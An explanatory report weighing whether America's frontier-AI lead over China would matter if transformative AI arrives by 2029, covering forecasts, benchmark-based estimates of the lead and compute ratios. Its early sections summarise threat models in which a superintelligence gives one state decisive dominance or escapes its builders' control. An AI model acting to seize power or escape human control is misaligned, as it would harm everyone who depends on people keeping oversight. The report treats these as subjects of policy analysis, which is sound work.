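# Would America's lead in AI still be a strategic advantage if transformative AI arrives by 2029?

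## What is being asked, and how plausible is early arrival?

American companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and the US government treats their lead over Chinese competitors as a national-security asset. AI companies, forecasters, scholars of international relations and critics of racing disagree about how valuable that lead would be if AI able to transform the economy and warfare arrived between late 2028 and late 2029. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use one word for several things.

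Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the defence analysts Kahl and Mitre credit OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the current American edge. Meta and xAI also train large models. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models). Several of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

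Building such models takes compute, meaning the AI chips and computing time available for research, training and running models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, and researchers have found that general capability rises fairly predictably with the amount of computation used in training, a pattern described by scaling laws. Better algorithms also help, because they reach the same result with less computation. Effective compute combines both gains in one number, so a company that doubles its chips and halves the computation needed for a given result has four times the effective compute. Compute is also where governments can most easily intervene. The United States does so through export controls, with which it and its allies limit sales to China of AI chips, chipmaking equipment and access to them.

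Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Most related terms describe what AI can do rather than its effects. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can automate most tasks that people perform, and artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, writes of "powerful AI" and compares it to a country of geniuses inside a data centre. A model could have any of these abilities some years before it changed an economy.

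Amodei's comparison also explains why governments care who leads. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence analysis. A state with such a workforce would have a new source of military and economic power, probably its largest. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Amodei's company, Anthropic, counts the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome, because AI could replace the human enforcers on whom repression has depended. Anthropic sells frontier models and competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in policies that hold them back. The argument may still be right, but it needs support from people without that interest.

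### Lead, capability gap and strategic advantage

A lead is the time, in months, by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. A capability gap is the difference in what the two sides' best models can do at one moment. The gap can grow even if the lead stays the same. If capability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need, and that length doubles every *d* months, then a lead of *L* months gives the leader's model a task length 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR put the doubling time at seven months, a figure that Amadori and colleagues cite. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). With a seven-month doubling time, a hypothetical six-month lead gives the leader's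 model a task length about 1.8 times the follower's. With a four-month doubling time, the ratio is about 2.8.

The gap can therefore widen even while the lead stays constant. A government still can't tell from the ratio whether the weaker model is already good enough for the job. A small difference in general ability matters a great deal if only one side's model can find the flaws in a power grid's software, but the better model may add little if both can.

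A strategic advantage is something a state can use to get what it otherwise could not. Better models are one part of it. Kahl and Mitre divide the "AI race" into five: innovation at the frontier, use by national-security organisations, use across the economy, control of the global infrastructure others build on, and a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should want to avoid. They judge that the United States has a narrow lead in the first and is in a far more precarious position in the others. For instance, American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly, while China installs more industrial robots than any other country. They expect that as frontier models become easier to obtain, adoption (the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, government and armed forces) will matter more than being first.

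The most ambitious claim for the lead is that it could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine and set out its reasoning in steps. First, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so human researchers no longer limit the pace. Progress then compounds, and the first actor to reach this point pulls further ahead. Other writers call this a software intelligence explosion if it happens without more chips. Next, the leader applies its AI to military research and production. Possible results include cyberattacks that can disable a rival's means of retaliation, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, and very large coordinated drone swarms. Finally, the leader uses these weapons, or the threat of them, to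 stop every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the doctrine's best-known proponents, thinks a lead of only months could be enough if the explosion is fast.

The chain also depends on the assumption that the people who build a superintelligence can direct it. Believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine accept most of the dominance doctrine's expectations about speed and power but reject this assumption. They think a lead in building such a system has no value to its owner, who would lose control along with everyone else. Believers in a third doctrine, replacement, expect AI to automate a great deal of work without giving any state a weapon that defeats all others. On that view, an American lead is worth roughly as much as leads in earlier industrial technologies, which were often very valuable but never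 gave a country mastery over nuclear powers.

Amodei compares a nation with powerful AI facing one without it, or one three years behind, to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Kahl and Mitre put China's top models only months behind. His comparison therefore describes a much larger lead than theirs, unless progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months matters as much as one of three years.

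Weaker strategic advantages require less. One is bargaining power. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies share chips and AI's economic gains among its members and deny the chips to adversaries, so that joining becomes steadily more attractive. Another advantage is better defence. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, revealed serious risks to banks and critical infrastructure, and a country that has such a model first can use it to find and repair its own weaknesses before a rival has the equivalent. A lead also allows time for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can catch up. A country six months ahead could in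 principle spend four of those months on testing and still be first.

None of these requires the power to disarm a nuclear state, and each could be worth having. But they compete with one another, because months a government spends on safety can't also be spent on bargaining or a head start in defence.

### How the lead became a goal of US policy

US chip controls predate the current talk of AGI. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, was in the small group that began work on them in 2021, and the administration imposed them in October 2022. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he recalled that officials had justified the controls by the chips' usefulness for nuclear-weapons modelling and code-breaking, before even considering very powerful AI. He still thinks the policy was right whatever happens with AGI. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider,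 connected the controls with a doctrine, named after Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Schneider also observed that other considerations kept the controls from meeting the strictest version of that doctrine.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay that The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* dates to October 2024, Amodei proposed what he called an entente. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as the stick and access to AI's benefits as the carrot. More and more countries would join, until the remaining adversaries found it better to give up competing than to face a stronger enemy.

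The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the plan within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose if either built AGI. He thinks humanity is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He would have each country set binding safety standards out of self-interest, develop controllable "tool AI" at full speed and hold back AGI until someone can show that it is safe. Tegmark and Amodei agree that smarter-than-human systems could take over, but they disagree about whether the people racing to build them will keep control. The value of the entente depends far more on that question than on how many months ahead the United States is.

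In January 2025, shortly before a new administration took office, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, made a blunt case for racing. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, called for several parallel programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project and promised American "dominance for the next century". The think tank conceded that the United States led only "for now" in model performance and that China was better organised in national ambition, adoption and infrastructure.

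Two months later, in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* (March 2025), Ezra Klein interviewed Buchanan, who had by then left government. Buchanan said the Biden team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. Klein complained that people who expected the most transformative technology in history within two or three years had little to propose when he asked what to do about it. The exchange showed that officials had worked out how to protect a lead but had given much less thought to what they would do with it.

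The Trump administration kept the goal but changed the approach. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a race for "global dominance" in AI, a phrase repeated on the Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race. In *Noteworthy* (2025), the Center for a New American Security's annotated edition of the plan, Janet Egan observes that President Biden's team relied heavily on restricting chips, whereas the new team is promoting American AI abroad. Her colleague Vivek Chilukuri sees a tension in asking allies to build on American technology while declaring dominance the aim, since foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers.

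By June 2026, cabinet members routinely spoke of AI as a race. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) included clips of two of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the administration wanted to keep America's lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States could not lose "the AI arms race".

The shared goal rests on two different theories of what the lead is for. David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, defined winning as having 80 percent of the world use American technology, according to Kahl and Mitre. Amodei rejects the aim of spreading a national technology stack as a habit left over from the internet and telecommunications. He expects AI to reset the whole contest as nuclear weapons did, or more so. Countries build market share over years, and a share of the chip or cloud market keeps some value whether transformative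 AI arrives in 2029 or 2049. If Amodei is right, the arrival date matters more, because most of the lead's value depends on who is ahead during a short period and when that period falls.

### Forecasts of arrival

Buchanan expects transformative AI before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. Most other forecasts concern something narrower. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target date for building an automated AI researcher. Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and update forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the first general AI system. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

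| Who, and when | Event | Date or pace |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | "Powerful AI", if the scaling laws hold | Within a year or two, so about mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher (a company target) | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Transformative AI | Before the end of the decade |
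| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Doubling of the length of task AI can complete | Every 4 to 4.5 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, on a demanding definition | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, on the same definition | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The two earliest dates come from companies that sell AI and raise money on its prospects, and one of those dates is a target. Such dates have also tended to slip. Amodei wrote in 2025 that a country of geniuses could exist "as soon as 2026 or 2027", but his later wording points to 2027 or 2028. Tegmark reported in October 2024 that the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI had dropped to 2027, but by July 2026 it stood at August 2028. Over those 21 months, the expected wait shortened by about a year at most.

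The long forecasts also have problems. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could upset the balance of power well before it met that test. The medians are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the typical expert considered 80 percent likely. A median of 2050 does not show how much probability the panel puts on arrival by 2029. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

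Once AI is capable enough, there will be a further delay before it transforms the economy or the balance of power, and the delay is probably longer for the economy. Firms have to reorganise before a new technology affects national output, but an intelligence agency with a much better tool for breaking into networks can use it within weeks. AI can count as transformative by changing either one, and a change in the balance of power is more plausible by late 2029.

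Taken together, the forecasts make early arrival a serious possibility but not the expected case, although a former White House adviser and the head of a leading AI company both consider it likely. Governments that wait to plan until the evidence is beyond dispute would be too late, because policy takes time to prepare. The first chip controls took from 2021 to October 2022, and Amodei thinks Congress can need several years to act, which is about as long as the whole period in question.

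If transformative AI arrives between late 2028 and late 2029, the value of the American lead would depend first on its size.

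## How far ahead is the United States?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are probably six or seven months behind the best American ones. Published estimates range from about six weeks to almost a year, and much of that spread comes from how people measure the lead.

### From test scores to months

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure a lead in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. Analysts can calculate the backward-looking gap from release dates, but they have to forecast the forward-looking gap using assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up AI research. Nearly all published figures measure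 the backward-looking gap, although the forward-looking gap should matter more to a government hoping to use a new capability before its rival has it.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb calculates the backward-looking gap as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the date the follower releases a model with score *S* and *T* is the date the leader first reached *S* or better.

The formula needs a scale on which old and new models both have scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The statistical method comes from exam scoring. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so a model can have a score without having taken every test. The top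 score on the index rises by about 15 points a year.

In an edition with data to December 2025, the best American score was 153.99, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. The best Chinese score was 145.28, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September. Dividing the difference by the yearly rise gives the lead:

(153.99 − 145.28) ÷ 15 = 0.58 years, or 7.0 months.

Release dates provide a check. OpenAI's o3 was the first American model to reach Qwen3-Max's score. It scored 146.76 and came out on 16 April 2025, 7.1 months before Gemini 3 Pro.

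The close agreement is partly luck. On 24 September, the day Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, the best American model was GPT-5, with a score of 150. The same calculations for that day give a lead of 3.8 months from the scores and 5.3 months from the dates. Over the next eight weeks, the first figure jumped because Google released a better model, and the second grew because no Chinese developer improved on Qwen3-Max. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153, which is nearly eleven months of progress at 15 points a year.

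Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. An average over several years is a safer guide than any single comparison.

The forward-looking gap is longer than the backward-looking gap whenever the follower improves more slowly than the leader. If both improve at a constant rate, the backward-looking gap is the difference in scores divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the follower's rate. For example, if the difference is 8.7 points and the follower gains a hypothetical 12 points a year, the follower needs 8.7 months to make the gains the leader made in seven.

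The blogger scaling01 estimated the gap in two ways, starting with Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. American models had reached Kimi K3's estimated index score 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The second estimate projected when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On the national trend, they would do so in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. On the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies, Moonshot and Zhipu, the gap would be 8.5 to 9 months. The Mythos Preview score was also an estimate, converted from a similar index that Anthropic publishes.

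### Two Chinese models under different tests

On 1 May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored the results with a simple version of item response theory, a method also used to mark exams. In this version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then rescales ability so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task.

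An eight-month lead can mean a large capability gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a typical task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models only on hacking and published the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and several simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack on one of these networks requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

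The developers and other analysts have published figures for the same two models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, and CAISI later assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as well.

| Chinese model | Basis of comparison | Closest American models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose, as read by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
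| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own statement, quoted by CFR | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
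| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

Since the models are the same, the differences within each group come from the tests. Developers choose benchmarks that suit them. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none tested hacking or handling very long documents. CAISI fixed its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its estimate of eight months more credible than the two months suggested by DeepSeek's selection. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but its figures are close to those of its British counterpart.

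AISI found a longer lag on whole attacks than on short tasks. It considers the whole-attack results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and because a model can stall either from a lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

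Other work on cyber gives similar figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. A model's measured ability therefore also depends on how much computing the tester allows, and a comparison that allows little may understate what a country with more chips could do.

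### Secret questions and hard ones

Developers can train a model on published test questions, on purpose or because copies are on the web. The model may then reproduce answers to questions it could not have solved. Private questions prevent this, and a recent change to a popular index shows how much they can matter.

On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. For the first time, tests with private questions or answers made up 60 percent of the weight. The best open-weight model had trailed the best closed one by 3 points, and the gap grew to 12 on the new version because the measure changed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome, concluded that the new version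 had removed score inflation caused by developers tuning their models to public questions.

But secrecy probably explains only part of the jump. ITHome reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell furthest behind on two tests. It scored 37 percent on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, against 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, against 63 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis doesn't list either test as private. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro did rank first among all models on one of the public tests, a set of command-line tasks.

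CAISI's results show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within six points of GPT-5.5 on a well-known public science test and within three on all three mathematics contests, where the best models were close to full marks. It was 34 points behind on a private software test, but also 39 points behind on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI did not count among its uncontaminated tests. A real gap between the two countries' models appears on difficult questions, even public ones, but not on easy questions, because all the models answer those correctly.

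### Percentages and categories

The smallest widely cited figure for the US lead comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which compares the best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench, a ranking of language models. The gap was 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that it was 3 percent by 5 October, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model at 83.4.

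A 3 percent difference in scores doesn't correspond to any particular lead in months, because LiveBench scores can't exceed 100. As both sides approach the maximum, the difference must shrink even if the follower stays just as many months behind. The difference looks larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14 percent more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's. Later that October, an updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's new index, against 58 for Anthropic's best model. Bloomberg's series is still evidence that Chinese models improved quickly on this kind of test between May and October, but it can't show that they had almost caught up in general. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

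Several of the other figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. Writers often treat this as a comparison between countries because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps Qwen3-Max closed, and the American company Thinking Machines publishes the weights of its Inkling models. The gap can also change with which models count as open. Artificial Analysis's 12-point gap counted Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been promised but not yet published. The best models with weights already available scored 32, which made the gap 26 points.

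Epoch AI has also found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its comparison of Chinese and American models since 2023 found a gap of seven months. The two figures cover different periods and different groups of models, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the index, almost the same as the 8.7 points that separated Gemini 3 Pro from Qwen3-Max when the lag was seven months. The capability gap barely narrowed, even though the lag was shorter, because the leaders had been improving faster.

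### Models that the public can't test

American companies also have models that outsiders can't compare with others. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model, though scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the same version. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described Silicon Valley's excitement that GLM-5.2 could match Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work. The Trump administration was then still debating how Anthropic should release two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, after the model found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

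Leaving out unreleased models affects the measures differently. A comparison of scores misses any advantage the strongest unreleased model has over the strongest released one. The forward-looking gap is also too short, because the follower has further to go than the public can see.

Counting withheld models changes the backward-looking gap only if one of them was the first to pass the follower's score. Including Mythos Preview made no difference to scaling01's figure for Kimi K3, because weaker American models had already passed K3's score. But counting o3, the model used in the calculation above, from its publication instead of its release would raise China's lag in November 2025 from seven months to about eleven. Epoch's table dates o3's publication to 20 December 2024, almost four months before its release. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have improved o3 between the two dates.

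Chinese companies also take time to release finished models, so only the difference between the two countries' delays should count toward the true lead. In scaling01's view, American companies test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to that lead. Nobody outside the companies has good data on these delays. If American delays grew longer, China would appear to catch up in public rankings even if nothing had changed inside the laboratories. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the true lead would then probably hold or even widen, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

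### The lead at the end of 2026

The size of the gap depends on when it is measured, because it widens and narrows in cycles. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a leading company found a new way to make models more useful and jumped ahead. Other developers then worked out how. In each era, open models took half as long as in the one before to catch up with the era's first closed model. The lead is not necessarily halving, because the leaders have released better models by the time the followers match the first one.

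The lead probably shrank between 2025 and the summer of 2026. AISI found that open models released in the first nine months of 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking, and that the two it tested in 2026 lagged by 4 to 7 months. In July, Kimi K3 scored within 3 points of Claude Fable 5, then the leader, on an older version of Artificial Analysis's index. The blogger scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from the same index, but thinks the index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

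The American lead grew again in the autumn, from 12 points in October to 18 by late November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new version of the index, and the best Chinese model, still Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Unlike the earlier jump from 3 points to 12, this increase came mostly from a better American model.

These November scores come from the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which estimates that Chinese models could soon trail by up to nine months. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It suggests the gap could grow to nine months if tighter limits on distillation (training a model on another's outputs) slow Chinese developers further, but gives no calculation. The article also reports, in a passage on cybersecurity, that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven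 months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is better evidence of the present lead.

Most informed observers give similar estimates of the lead. ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven months, and *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, at six and a half. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said in October that it was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). These estimates may not be independent, since anyone discussing the subject has probably seen the published measurements.

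At the same event as Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, agreed that America was ahead in frontier models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Qian points out a similar contrast in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Over the past year, evaluations kept finding Chinese models behind while commentators kept describing China as catching up. She thinks people confuse the gap between models with China's strengths in other areas.

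The best evidence suggests that American models reached the level of China's current best models six or seven months before China did, though anything from four to nine months is plausible. China would probably need longer to match the newest American models, perhaps nine months to a year, but that estimate depends largely on one blogger's projections.

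## What holds the lead up, and will it last until 2029?

The American lead rests mainly on compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Time that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". China has good researchers and plenty of electricity, but export controls and a shortage of capital limit how many advanced chips its companies can buy, and its own factories can't yet make up the shortfall.

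### What the chips are for

AI researchers test many methods on small models before they commit to a large one, and this takes a lot of compute. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research and the rest to train and run its public models. Chips that serve customers also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, so Carnegie expects a national advantage in compute to compound.

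RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that a chip shortage hurts a whole industry more than it hurts any one model. A Chinese company can often gather enough chips for one good training run, but that leaves fewer for serving its customers and for the experiments behind its next model. China can therefore release competitive models even while export controls slow it down.

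Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that better algorithms can't get around the chip shortage, because companies discover them by running experiments, and experiments need chips. That is a good argument about discovery, but a company can also copy algorithms that others discovered, and these are easier to copy than an advantage in chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* observes that rivals learn each other's methods by reading papers, questioning each other's models and hiring each other's staff, and suggests that this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another.

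### How many chips each country has

Companies keep their chip holdings secret. "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have," Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, told Time. Published estimates of the American advantage also count different things, so they range from threefold to fiftyfold.

The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had about 15 percent. It expects those shares to hold through 2027. According to public reports, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025, and the forecasters think export controls make compute around 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Those figures imply that American companies were buying 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, slightly more than the fivefold advantage the United States already had.

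*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) and China 4.6 million. This threefold ratio understates the American advantage because it counts every accelerator equally, however powerful it is. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, but it may still be too high because it includes 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 in 2025. Replacing the 1.9 million with those figures would raise the ratio to about 4.3.

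ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adjusts for chip quality by converting every chip into its equivalent in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including smuggled and rented chips, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

New production favours the United States much more heavily. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Huawei's output of computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026 if no American chips reached China. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a separate Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei's production of AI computing capacity at only 1 to 2 percent of America's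 in 2026.

China is much closer to America in the chips it has than in the chips it makes, because much of its stock came from Nvidia, through legal sales or smuggling. American companies are adding chips so fast that most of the compute in use in 2029 will probably come from chips made after 2025. If Nvidia's chips stopped reaching Chinese companies altogether, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from around five toward the much larger ratios for chip production.

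National totals can mislead, however, because individual companies train the models. In one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. The AI Futures Project thinks Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
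| CSIS | Number of accelerators, end of 2025 | 3.1 times |
| AI Futures Project | Share of the world's advanced AI chips, 2024 | 5 times |
| Epoch AI | Anthropic's yearly compute spending against MiniMax's and Zhipu's combined | Over 10 times |
| Institute for Progress | Compute from chips made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling to China | 21 to 49 times |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 and 2027 | 25 and 50 times |

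China could improve its position without new chips by giving one project most of the chips it has. CSIS argues that China needs only one laboratory with enough compute to keep up, and that it could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American clusters when CSIS was writing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts 10 percent of the world's compute into one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, so its compute advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.5 to 2.

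There is little sign of such pooling so far. Beijing launched a national computing network in 2022 with a target of 300 exaflops of computing speed by 2025. By CSIS's count, five American companies together had about 30 times that target at the end of 2024. According to reports from November 2026, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba were each making their own arrangements for chips.

### From a ratio to months

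A compute ratio can be converted into a lead in months. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold every year, and the follower always has 1/*R* as much. The follower has today what the leader had *L* months ago, so *g*^(*L*/12) = *R*. Taking logarithms gives

months = 12 × ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g*).

For example, if an American company has 16 times its Chinese rival's effective compute, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the lead is 13 months. Growth that fast could come from using 4.3 times as much training compute each year and making algorithms three times as efficient. With fivefold growth the lead would be about 21 months, and with twentyfold growth about 11.

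| Ratio of effective compute | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 13 times a year | Growth of 20 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 11 | 18 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| 16 | 21 months | 13 months | 11 months |

Faster growth shortens the lead, measured in time, because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently. It doesn't narrow the capability gap, since the leader still has 16 times the follower's effective compute.

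The formula assumes that both sides use equally good algorithms and devote the same share of their chips to improving models. Epoch AI adds that effective compute is a simplification, because it treats a better algorithm as equally helpful at every scale. If the best algorithms help most when a company has many chips, copying them helps a company with few chips less than the formula implies.

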